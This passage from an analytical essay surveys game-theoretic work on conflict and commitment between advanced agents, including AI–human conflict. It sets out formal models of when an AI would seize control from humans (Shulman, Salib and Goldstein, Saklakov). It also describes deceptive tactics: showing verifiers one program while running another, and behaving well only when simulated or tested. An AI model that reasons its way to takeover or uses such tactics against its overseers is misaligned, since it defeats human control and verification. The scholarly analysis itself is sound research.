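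*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes two papers that reach opposite conclusions about this claim. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) apply a Cold War game in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that players reach if each thinks the other is as likely to attack as not. The strike example is a game of this kind, because its threshold of one third is below one half. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that civilisations unable to communicate may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear alone makes both attack. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that detecting one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist and that something keeps them from attacking. Two civilisations that drew this conclusion would avoid the trap. But Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraint is, so a civilisation that accepted their argument still wouldn't know whether the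 restraint applied to the neighbour it had found.

### Survivors and witnesses

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) accepts much of the case for attacking but asks whether an attack would work. Peaceful intentions may be impossible to verify across interstellar distances, and any fast spacecraft is also a weapon. At half the speed of light, 1,000 kilograms carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear arsenal. An American study group reasoned similarly in 1954, when it advised President Eisenhower to consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat.

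To escape punishment, an attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all with enough force, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third party willing and able to attack it in response. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure of each, the chance is 34 percent.

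These figures probably overstate the danger, because they count every failure as leading to a counter-attack. Korhonen admits that survivors might prefer to hide. They would have plenty of time to recover if they chose to, although 5,000 survivors growing at 1 percent a year would take about 1,400 years to reach seven billion, twice as long as the paper states.

An 18.5 percent chance of punishment doesn't rule out an attack either, because A has to compare it with the danger of doing nothing. If retaliation would be as bad as being attacked first, A gains by striking only if it thinks the chance that B would otherwise destroy it is above 18.5 percent. That threshold stays the same however terrible destruction may be, because A risks destruction whether or not it strikes. A small doubt about B therefore no longer justifies a strike, which defeats the strongest form of the claim.

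An invulnerable civilisation would have little to fear from retaliation, but it would also gain no security by attacking. Opacity can even discourage an attack. Korhonen points out that a weak-looking target might be a decoy built by a stronger civilisation to draw out aggressors.

Part of this argument depends on distance. Korhonen estimates that even with a million civilisations in the galaxy, an attacker's information would be about 400 years old by the time its weapons arrived. Two agents in the same data centre face no such delay. But software is easy to copy, and if B keeps a backup on a machine that A doesn't know about, the problem of survivors is worse for A.

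### Agents nobody has noticed

Korhonen's witnesses raise a problem for any argument about two agents, since neither can be sure that there are no others. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. Dam's own model drops that assumption. An agent that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, while agents that the first hasn't noticed may attack the first, help it or strike the second.

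Dam's main example makes the case for striking as strong as possible. B is certain to attack A in every step after the first. A survives a step without attacks 90 percent of the time, B's attack destroys A 99 percent of the time, and A's strike destroys B 90 percent of the time. A wants to survive for as many steps as it can. Over three steps, it can expect to survive to the start of 2.63 if it strikes in the first and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better by *m* = 0.72.

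Now suppose unnoticed agents might act. In the worst case for striking, they destroy B immediately whatever A does, then protect A if it held back and attack it if it struck. Holding back can then be better than striking by almost *a*(*n* − 1), where *a* is A's chance of surviving a quiet step and *n* is the number of later steps. In the example, that is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If *w* is the probability that an unnoticed agent acts, striking is guaranteed to be the better choice only if

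*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

The limit is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9), or 0.445, with two later steps, and it falls to 0.039 with two hundred. Over the longer period, striking gives A about 9.2 steps and doing nothing gives it 1.9, so *m* is only about 7.3. It can't be much larger, because A has a 10 percent chance of perishing in every step even after it has destroyed B. A protector that kept A safe throughout could add almost 0.9 × 199, or 179 steps. A could therefore lose more by driving away a protector it hadn't noticed when it looks further ahead.

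The steep fall therefore depends on nearly perfect help. If unnoticed agents never help, the limit for striking is about 0.47 over both periods. The limit also rises if they are too far away to respond quickly. With six later steps, it is 0.398 if they can respond in the first and 0.768 if they can't respond until the fifth.

Above the limit, striking may still be the best choice given A's actual beliefs, because Dam proves only that some belief about the unnoticed agents would make another choice better. In one of Dam's examples, a strike protects the agent that makes it, because it draws a weak attacker whose presence makes a stronger one look elsewhere. Doing nothing and collaborating face the same kind of limit, which is always below one half if A assumes nothing about outsiders. But if A can assume that outsiders never help, the limit for collaborating with a reliable partner reaches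 0.85 in one example, while the limit for striking stays below one half.

Dam's result weakens any argument that infers a decision to strike from facts about A and B alone. It matters less in a data centre where the operator can list every tenant. There, A can expect an identifiable third party to notice an attack, and can consider how the operator would respond.

### When an AI would fight people rather than trade with them

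In an important special case of the claim, one side is human. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considers an AI that is indifferent to people and has a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating them. Shulman argues that lowering this chance makes the AI less dangerous both because it is less likely to win and because it has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating compared with fighting.

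Suppose an AI gets 1 if it takes over, 0 if it tries and fails, and 0.3 if it cooperates. It tries only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If the AI knows its chance is 20 percent, it won't try, so the risk of a takeover is zero rather than 20 percent. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further and argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that an AI with aims unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

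Trade protects people less as the AI gets stronger, because the AI becomes more likely to win a conflict and may be able to replace its human partners with better ones. For a related reason, Goldstein limits his analysis of war to AI with roughly human-level power. A side that is overwhelmingly stronger loses almost nothing by fighting.

Even if trade is valuable, the two sides may not be able to rely on it. Salib and Goldstein made this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, using payoffs that *From Conflict to Coexistence* reproduces:

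| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. The model assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, that they meet once, and that whoever attacks a passive opponent wins decisively. In this model, even people who could read the AI's values perfectly would attack it and would be right to expect an attack in return, so the conflict does not depend on opacity.

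Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make enforceable contracts. An AI with these rights could earn more from people over time, and would lose those earnings by attacking them. In the table, peace would have to be worth more than 5,000 to each side to remove the incentive to attack a peaceful opponent. The AI would also have to trust the courts not to take its property once people no longer needed the AI.

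Modest gains from trade may not be enough to keep peace between people and an AI. *From Conflict to Coexistence* models an economy in which the two already depend on each other to some extent. Peace is worth 3,500 to each, but the AI gets 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans, so it attacks, and people respond in kind. With deeper dependence, peace is worth 4,000 to each, while an unprovoked attack gives the AI 3,000 or humans 2,000, so both prefer peace if they expect it. Fear could still start a war, because a side that is attacked still gets 500 if it also attacks and 0 if it doesn't. But the AI would attack only if it thought humans were more than 67 percent likely to attack, and humans only if they thought the AI was more than 80 percent likely to.

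### Saklakov's model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI that doesn't mind harming people would seize control. The AI earns a reward *r* in every step it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each step. It can take over at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. Its discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more it values later rewards. Its incentive to take over is

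Δ = −*C* + *γr*/(1 − *γ*) − *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

The middle term is what the AI earns after a takeover, starting in the next step, and the last term is what it expects to earn under human control. With *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, these are 99 and 50.25, so the AI takes over if it would lose less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward by doing so.

Saklakov then argues that if both sides know Δ and it is zero or more, there is no stable peace, because people will try to shut the AI down before it can attack. If Δ is negative, peace can last. (An AI with Δ at exactly zero has no positive reason to attack, so the argument is weaker there.)

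The formula assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that people shut the AI down for good if it fails. The middle term is then multiplied by *s*. With *γ* = 0.99 and *C* = 1, the AI needs these chances of success before it will try:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying under human control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
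| 0.1% | 91.0 | 93% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 52% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10% |

So Saklakov's AI is much less dangerous if its takeover might fail, as Shulman argued, especially when people seldom shut it down. But an extremely patient AI will still attempt a takeover that is unlikely to succeed. If *γ* is 0.9999 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, the AI's expected reward is only about 99 steps' worth under human control and almost 10,000 after a takeover, so a 1 percent chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

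The formula also gives the AI the same reward per step before and after a takeover. If working with people doubled its reward, in the case with *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01 it would expect 100.5 from staying and 99 from taking over. It would stay even if a takeover were certain to succeed and caused it no loss.

The assumption that both sides know Δ matters more here, because it removes opacity from the model. Suppose people get 1 from trusting a peaceful AI, −9 from trusting one that attacks, and 0 from shutting it down first. If they can't tell which kind they face, they should trust it only if they think the chance of an attack is below 10 percent. They will therefore sometimes trust an AI with a positive Δ and sometimes shut down one with a negative Δ. Saklakov partly accepts this, concluding that people must be able to see that an AI is safe.

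Doubt about an AI's values can also give it the incentive to take over that people fear. With *γ* = 0.9 and *C* = 3, if the chance of shutdown is 5 percent per step, Δ is about −0.9 and the AI prefers to cooperate. If people become more suspicious and the chance rises to 10 percent, Δ becomes about +0.7 and the AI prefers to take over, even though its values haven't changed. Better evidence of those values could have kept people from becoming more suspicious, so opacity contributes to the conflict here by making a shutdown more likely.

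### When opacity alone would be enough

The two sides Salib and Goldstein describe fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants. In the strike example, harmless agents can remain at peace even though they can't read each other at all. Opacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict. Similarly, Clifton counts private information as a cause of conflict only when its holder also has a reason not to disclose it.

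For hostility to follow from opacity in every encounter between advanced agents, all of this would have to be true:

- A hostile agent can cheaply imitate anything a harmless one does, so neither side ever becomes confident about the other.
- The remaining doubt outweighs everything a strike would cost, including future trade.
- A strike is almost certain to leave no survivor, backup or witness able to hit back.
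- The agents can't settle by the odds, either because they disagree about who would win or because neither can bind itself to the result.

Only the first of these conditions is about reading values, and greater capability can affect the others in either direction. More capable agents may be able to attack faster and hide their advantages better, but they may also be better at hiding backups and designing deals that neither side can break.

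An assessor can often check the third condition without knowing what either agent wants. If B's only copy runs in the shared data centre, A could destroy B in one attack. If B keeps working copies elsewhere, A has much less to gain by striking first. But B then has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to attack unless A also keeps copies elsewhere.

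## Making a commitment credible to an agent that cannot see your values

Several of the settlements described so far depend on a promise. For example, when A expected to lose ground to B, peace depended on B handing over 0.3 of the second month's block, although by then B could get away with handing over only 0.2. If the month has 720 hours, B has promised 216 of them and would gain 72 by breaking its word.

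Agent A could believe agent B's promise for two reasons. A may think B will want to keep the promise, because B cares about honesty, its reputation or future trade, but to judge that, A has to work out what B values. Or A may see that B can't break the promise, or can't gain by breaking it, and then A needs to know much less about what B wants.

A good record is weak evidence of the first kind when the stakes are rising. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that agents with very long-term aims would mostly be honest while little is at stake, whatever they plan to do later. B could lose one hour on each of fifty kept promises and still gain overall by breaking the one worth 72. Claude's honesty at low stakes in Payne's crisis games was similarly misleading.

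### Deposits and small steps

B could leave a deposit with the data centre's operator, who returns it only if B hands over the full 216 hours. If the deposit is 80 hours on B's other machines, breaking the promise would gain B 72 hours but lose it 80. A doesn't need to know how much B values an hour, as long as B values all hours about equally. If B deposited its archive of past forecasts instead, A would have to guess how much B values the archive.

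A has to verify that the deposit exists, that B can't take it back, and that the operator can tell whether B kept its word. If the operator judges correctly only 90 percent of the time, B loses the deposit with probability 0.9 if it cheats and 0.1 if it doesn't. Cheating then raises B's expected loss by only 80 percent of the deposit, so B has to put up more than 90 hours instead of 72. The arrangement also fails if B becomes strong enough in the second month to seize the deposit, or if A receives forfeited deposits and can fake a breach.

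The parties can also divide an exchange into small steps. Suppose A owes B 100 hours of fast storage and B owes A 100 processor-hours. If A delivers everything first, B can keep its 100 hours. If they trade one hour at a time, neither can lose more than one hour. But at the last step, B has nothing more to gain by delivering. If A foresees this, it will withhold its own last hour, which removes B's reason to deliver the one before. The same reasoning can continue back to the first step and prevent the exchange altogether, just as it undermined the chain store's threats in Selten's argument.

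A small deposit from each side removes the incentive to stop early. Stopping early never gains either side more than one hour, so a deposit of two hours each is enough for the whole exchange. A single delivery of 100 hours would need a deposit of more than 100. Each side has to check every delivery as it arrives. Small deliveries don't help with things that can't be divided, such as a secret, and they may fail if the early ones make one side strong enough to take the rest.

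### Enforcement by a third party or a machine

The operator could also program the scheduler to give A its 216 hours in the second month whatever B does. A then has to verify that the operator controls the scheduler, has no reason to favour B, and will still be in charge next month. If the operator can only punish B afterwards, A also needs to know whether B would mind the punishment, which again requires knowing B's values.

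An automatic mechanism removes the enforcer's discretion. Leskelä gives the example of Soviet control systems that could trigger a nuclear response from sensor readings alone. A rival may find such a device easier to understand than the intelligent agent that built it. But the builder can still arrange the surroundings so that the device never triggers, or triggers for the wrong reason. Unusual weather has also contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union told outsiders little about its systems, although a threat can only deter rivals who know about it.

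Simple devices suit threats of destruction better than trade, because a trade agreement usually has too many conditions to build into one.

### Successors and jointly built systems

B may be too complicated for A to understand, but B could hand the decision to something simpler. For example, B might train a small program whose only task is to divide the second month's hours, and let A watch the training. Companies do something similar when they pay a manager to keep the firm in a market rather than to maximise its profit. A rival who knows the contract will expect the manager to stay, even where the owners would have left.

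This works only if A can verify how B trained the successor, that the successor controls the hours, and that B can't override or replace it. Leskelä notes that a successor as complex as the original agent would be no easier to trust, even if it had different aims. A very simple successor is easier to audit, but carrying out a deal in a changing environment may take a competent agent, which could be B itself.

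A and B could also build a system together. The last section described a joint successor that takes over both agents' resources. Leskelä considers a more limited system, an arbitrator that only checks whether agents intend to keep their commitments. Each agent watches the construction, so neither can easily bias it. The arbitrator would need far more computing power than the agents it checks, and its computing power would have to keep growing as theirs did.

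Nobody knows how much more capable than the agents an arbitrator would have to be to read their values. Biologists have billions of neurons and have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but they still can't explain most of what it does. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator's cost also limits its use. In the two-month example, a fight destroys 0.2, so A and B wouldn't pay more than that to prevent one.

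Agents might do some of this checking for one another. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for each to the other. But errors accumulate along such a chain. If each judgment of trust is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81 percent of the time.

Because many of these methods require both sides to take part, Leskelä concludes that agents may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. The target of a threat has little reason to help the extortionist prove that the threat is genuine, although the extortionist doesn't need that help if the threat relies on a destructive device that anyone can understand at a glance.

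### Programs that read each other

Software agents can commit in a way that people cannot, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers players who submit programs to act for them, where each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. In one example, which resembles the data centre, two programmers decide whether to open private resources such as disk space to public use.

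In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get −1. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

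A can submit this program without knowing anything about B's values. If B submits the same program, A gets −1. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and A gets at least −2, which is the most it could guarantee itself.

Tennenholtz proves a general version for any game with a finite number of strategies. Programs like the one above can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the agents still have to settle on one of the many possible equilibria.

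Exact matching is fragile. If B's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Two developers who independently had the same idea would end up with mutual defection.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, instead of requiring their code to match. Two programs of this kind can cooperate even if their code differs. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

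*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can run another program without understanding it. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates what the other program does against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one cooperates outright, after about 20 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies the one it simulated, so both programs cooperate in the actual game.

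A program that always defects would get −2 against this design 95 percent of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of −1.9. It would do better to cooperate and get −1. The player using Oesterheld's design averages −2.05 against the defector, slightly worse than the −2 it would get by always defecting. Accepting this small loss lets the design tolerate differently written opponents.

With three players, the design may never finish running, because each program has to simulate two others, and each of those starts an average of 1.9 more simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

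These designs also require that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated. If it could, it might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, just as an opportunist that recognises a test behaves well until the test is over.

### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

B could show A a cooperative program but run a different one. The LessWrong commenter who predicted war between advanced agents relied on this possibility. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also treats it as an obstacle to putting program equilibrium into practice.

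Computer hardware offers a partial answer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe how such hardware can provide remote attestation, cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running inside a genuine sealed area. A could compare the program's digital fingerprint with that of the code B displayed.

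That shows A which program runs inside the sealed area but not whether that program controls anything outside. B could run the displayed program there, ignore its output, and let a second program use the processors. To prevent this, the data centre would need a scheduler that accepted B's requests only if the attested program had signed them, and A would have to check the scheduler too. Leskelä similarly worries that an agent that redesigns itself to be readable may first have changed something important in its surroundings.

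If B is a neural network, the fingerprint confirms that B is running the same network A has seen, but A may still be unable to predict what that network will do. Simulating it helps only if A tests the situations that matter.

### When the commitment is hard to see

Even a genuine commitment works only if the other side learns of it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that a slight chance of misreading the leader's move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. The payoffs below come from Bagwell's example, as reproduced in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016). In data-centre terms, A first loads a heavy or light set of jobs, and B then gives way or holds its ground.

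| | B gives way | B holds its ground |
|---|---|---|
| A loads heavy jobs | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 1 |
| A loads light jobs | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

Heavy jobs give A one unit less than light ones whatever B does. But B prefers to give way if it sees heavy jobs and to hold its ground if it sees light ones. So if B sees A's choice perfectly, A loads heavy jobs and gets 5 instead of 4.

Now suppose B's monitor is wrong 1 percent of the time. If B is certain that A will load heavy jobs, it will treat a reading of "light" as an error and still give way. A can then switch to light jobs and get 6, so B was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, A loads light jobs and B holds its ground whatever the monitor shows. A gets 4, the same as if it could not commit.

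van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which the agents randomise, that comes close to the original outcome when the noise is small. With a 1 percent error rate, A loads heavy jobs 99 percent of the time. B always gives way if the monitor shows heavy jobs, and gives way 49 percent of the time if it shows light ones.

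A reading of "light" is then equally likely to be correct or wrong, so B is indifferent between its two replies. B gives way after that reading just often enough to make A indifferent too. A averages 4.99, almost the full value of its commitment. A still averages 4.5 if the monitor is right only 75 percent of the time. Below that accuracy, Turocy finds no equilibrium of this kind until the monitor is wrong so often that B can take each reading to mean the opposite.

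*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested which equilibrium people reach in a similar game, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. Over five rounds, the number of leaders who chose the committed action rose from 13 to 19 with 1 percent noise and from 7 to 14 with 10 percent noise. So commitment kept much of its value in practice, at least among economics students who had a few rounds to learn.

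If the follower must give up some payoff to observe the commitment, the effect is similar to that of noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even when this loss is small, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move at all. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to look, so the leader has no reason to commit. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players choose better options more often but not always, as in the softmax formula. Highly rational agents may therefore have more trouble than people do with commitments of this kind.

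All of this assumes that B knows A's values. If B doesn't, the commitment can work despite the noise. Suppose a few As would never load heavy jobs, and B can't tell which. B then has a reason to believe a reading of "light". With 1 percent noise, B will follow its monitor as long as more than 1 percent of As are of this kind. Ordinary As can then load heavy jobs every time and average 4.98, without anyone randomising. If B learned to read A's values perfectly, it would know when it was facing an ordinary A, and the problem Bagwell identified would return. Better reading can therefore weaken a commitment that worked because B was unsure of A's values, although the mixed equilibrium would still be available.

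### Proving what one wants

So far A and B have tried to make commitments while keeping their values hidden. If they could prove their values, they might disclose them voluntarily. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the standard argument for this, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose the operator gives each tenant as many hours as it thinks the tenant can use well. Each tenant's true figure is 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 hours, all equally likely, and any tenant can prove its figure by opening its logs. If everyone stayed silent, each would get the average of 300, so tenants at 400 and 500 open their logs. The average among the silent ones drops to 200, so those at 300 open theirs, and then those at 200. The operator can then infer that any tenant still silent is at 100. The same reasoning exposed the weak defender in Mattsson and colleagues' game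 when its AI adviser said nothing.

Unravelling stops if silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose half the tenants keep no logs and so can't prove their hours. Tenants at 100 and 200 hours can then stay silent and be mistaken for them. The silent group averages about 257 hours, so only tenants at 300 or more gain by opening their logs. This limit matters here because an agent with opaque values may be unable to prove them even if it would like to.

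Disclosure also stops if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and a firm B in the base game gains nothing by proving its type. It also stops if proving one fact reveals another that the other side could exploit.

### Disclosing only to an agent that has committed itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate that last problem with two countries on the verge of war. One could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. If it refuses for that reason, the countries may fight even though both would have preferred a deal.

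In the base game, suppose half of Bs are yielding and B can prove its type only by opening its machines, which have a security flaw in one of two places. Exploiting the flaw gains A 0.1 and loses B 0.2, but trying the wrong place loses A 0.15. Guessing would lose A 0.025 on average, so A tries only if B opens its machines and reveals where the flaw is. If a firm B stays silent, A demands 0.9, they fight, and B gets 0.4. If it opens its machines, A demands only 0.6 but also exploits the flaw, which leaves B with 0.2. A firm B therefore stays silent and fights.

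Suppose both agents use commitment devices that can inspect each other. B's device opens the machines only if A's device is bound to leave the flaw alone and accept agreed terms. In this example, the terms give B half the block if it is firm and 0.15 of the block if it is yielding.

| | A's average payoff | Firm B's payoff | Yielding B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
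| Conditional disclosure | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Both agents gain without fighting. If B is the yielding type, it can't claim the firm type's share, because the devices check B's type before they settle. If either agent submits a different device, the other discloses nothing and fights, so neither agent gains by deviating.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices make every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, provided each type gets at least what it could get if the others tried to punish it. An outcome is efficient here if, given the agents' actual types, no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another. The devices avoid the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified because they disclose only the truth, and the theorem covers parties that can misreport their values.

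The proof assumes that agents can verify one another's types, that each agent's commitment device can respond to the other's, and that the commitments hold. It also assumes that the agents start with the same probabilities for the possible types and can coordinate on a shared random signal. Even then, an efficient outcome is only one possible equilibrium. The agents may end up in a worse one or choose incompatible devices.

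Like Tennenholtz's program, the devices in the main proof recognise only exact counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's design, so that a program cooperates with any other program that discloses its type and plays its part. This version is slightly exploitable because it occasionally cooperates unconditionally. If it does so with a probability of 1 percent at each level of simulation, a cheating program can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

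### Secrets shared for one negotiation

Reading an agent's program may reveal its secrets before it has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what they agreed to disclose and do, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

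Schlegel and Sun develop the related idea of an agent that can commit to forget. A person can't prove that they have forgotten a secret, but a copy of a language model running in sealed hardware could examine the secret, report a decision and then be deleted. A seller could therefore let a buyer's model inspect information before the buyer pays for it, because a buyer who declined would keep none of the information.

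Credible forgetting would also help with the ratchet effect, which led B to run pointless jobs. If a copy of A read the figures inside sealed hardware, divided this month's hours and was then deleted, B would have less reason to disguise its needs.

The terms of a deal can still reveal a secret. In the last example, a B that receives 0.15 of the block must be the yielding type, even if every record of the negotiation is erased. The hardware can hide where B's flaw is, but it can hide B's type only if both types get the same terms.

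Parts of this technology are already in use. Intel, AMD and ARM have developed forms of sealed hardware, and Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that confidential computing slows NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7 percent. They also list attacks that extract secrets by observing a chip's timing or memory access patterns. They think a 2025 proposal by Stephenson and colleagues for non-disclosure agreements designed for negotiations between AI agents still faces problems with compliance and leaks.

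Full conditional disclosure is much further from being practical. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability it requires, and they left open how to build their program with machine learning. Developers working separately might also build devices that can't verify one another.

A simpler use of sealed hardware looks more feasible. One owner could enter the highest price they would pay and another the lowest they would accept, and the hardware would reveal only whether a deal is possible. The owners supply the prices, so nobody has to interpret a neural network, but the hardware can't stop an owner from entering a false price. Disclosing what an AI agent itself wants is harder, because someone would first have to express its values in a form the other side could check.

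## Avoiding incompatible commitments

Two agents can each make a believable commitment and still fight if their commitments are incompatible. This can be more likely when agents can read each other's values, because an agent can gain by acquiring tougher values if others see them and adapt.

### Choosing tougher values

In the base game, a yielding B got 0.1 when A could read its values perfectly. Suppose B can rewrite its values so that it wants the block badly enough to be a firm type. A sees the change and demands only 0.6, so B gets 0.4. B would now actually fight, so a better reading won't expose it as an imitator. It doesn't have to fight, because A knows not to demand more.

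If every yielding B changes in this way, A gets 0.6 from every B. If A couldn't read values, the yielding Bs would have no reason to change, and A would average 0.65 when half of all Bs are yielding. With that mix of Bs, A's ability to read values prevents every fight but lowers its average payoff by 0.05.

The change can also go in a friendlier direction. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that a person known to blush when lying has an advantage wherever trust matters. His model explains tastes that bind people to actions they will later find unattractive, such as keeping a promise after they have received the benefit.

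According to *What to maximize if you must*, a player in almost every game benefits from some distortion of its true payoffs. A small distortion keeps the player's choice close to the best one, so it loses almost nothing directly, but others may change their responses enough to matter.

The benefit depends on others seeing the distortion. *Recent Developments in Evolution* describes observable preferences as a form of commitment. If opponents can't see them, the player whose preferences match its real interests does best. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a review by Alger and Weibull (2019), similarly reports that evolution favours purely self-interested preferences only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When everyone knows everyone's preferences, purely self-interested ones are unstable in virtually all games.

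In Chicken, a driver who hates swerving does better than an ordinary one even if others have only a slight chance of seeing its values, as long as such drivers are rare. Two ordinary drivers can settle into swerving 90 percent of the time, which gives each −0.1 on average. If A comes to hate swerving so much that it always drives on, and B sees this, B swerves and A gets 1. If B doesn't see it, B still swerves 90 percent of the time, and A averages −0.1. So if B sees A's values with probability *s*, A averages −0.1 + 1.1*s*, which is more than an ordinary driver gets for any *s* above zero.

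B can reason the same way. If both can see each other's values perfectly, but each has to choose its values before seeing what the other has chosen, the payoffs are:

| | B keeps its values | B toughens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its values | −0.1 each | A −1, B 1 |
| A toughens | A 1, B −1 | −10 each |

Deciding whether to toughen is itself a game of Chicken, played one stage earlier. Each agent gains by toughening if it thinks the other is less than about 11 percent likely to do so. If both think this, they both toughen and crash, even though each can see exactly what the other wants. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each toughens 11 percent of the time. They then crash in about 2 percent of encounters instead of 1 percent, and their average loss doubles to 0.2.

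Over many encounters, selection may remove the waste caused by incompatible commitments. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied populations whose members see one another's preferences always, never or with some probability. Stable outcomes must be efficient if preferences are always visible. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, which can be wasteful. Even a tiny chance of observation can destabilise some of these wasteful equilibria. But selection works by eliminating agents whose commitments clash, so it can't help two powerful agents that meet only once.

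### The commitment race

If A toughens its values first and B sees this in time, B does better to keep its own values and swerve. Each therefore wants to be first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this pressure for agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to adapt, so being first need not mean committing earlier in time.

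The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Suppose verification takes an hour, and each AI plans to lock in its demand at a random moment in the same day unless it has already seen the other do so. Their demands are incompatible about 8 percent of the time. If fear of coming second makes both pick a moment in the first two hours, that rises to 75 percent.

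Agents that race to commit also do so while knowing little. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve early to punish bullies but adopt different definitions of a fair deal, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. Suppose A values every hour of the month equally, B can use at most half of them, and a fight would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, which gives each half the month. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so A gets two thirds of the month and B gets one third, which is two thirds of what it can use. If A has committed to fight unless it gets two thirds, and B unless it gets half, they fight, although each only meant to resist exploitation. Even if they had chosen the same definition, their demands could still conflict, because A might be wrong about how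 many hours B can use.

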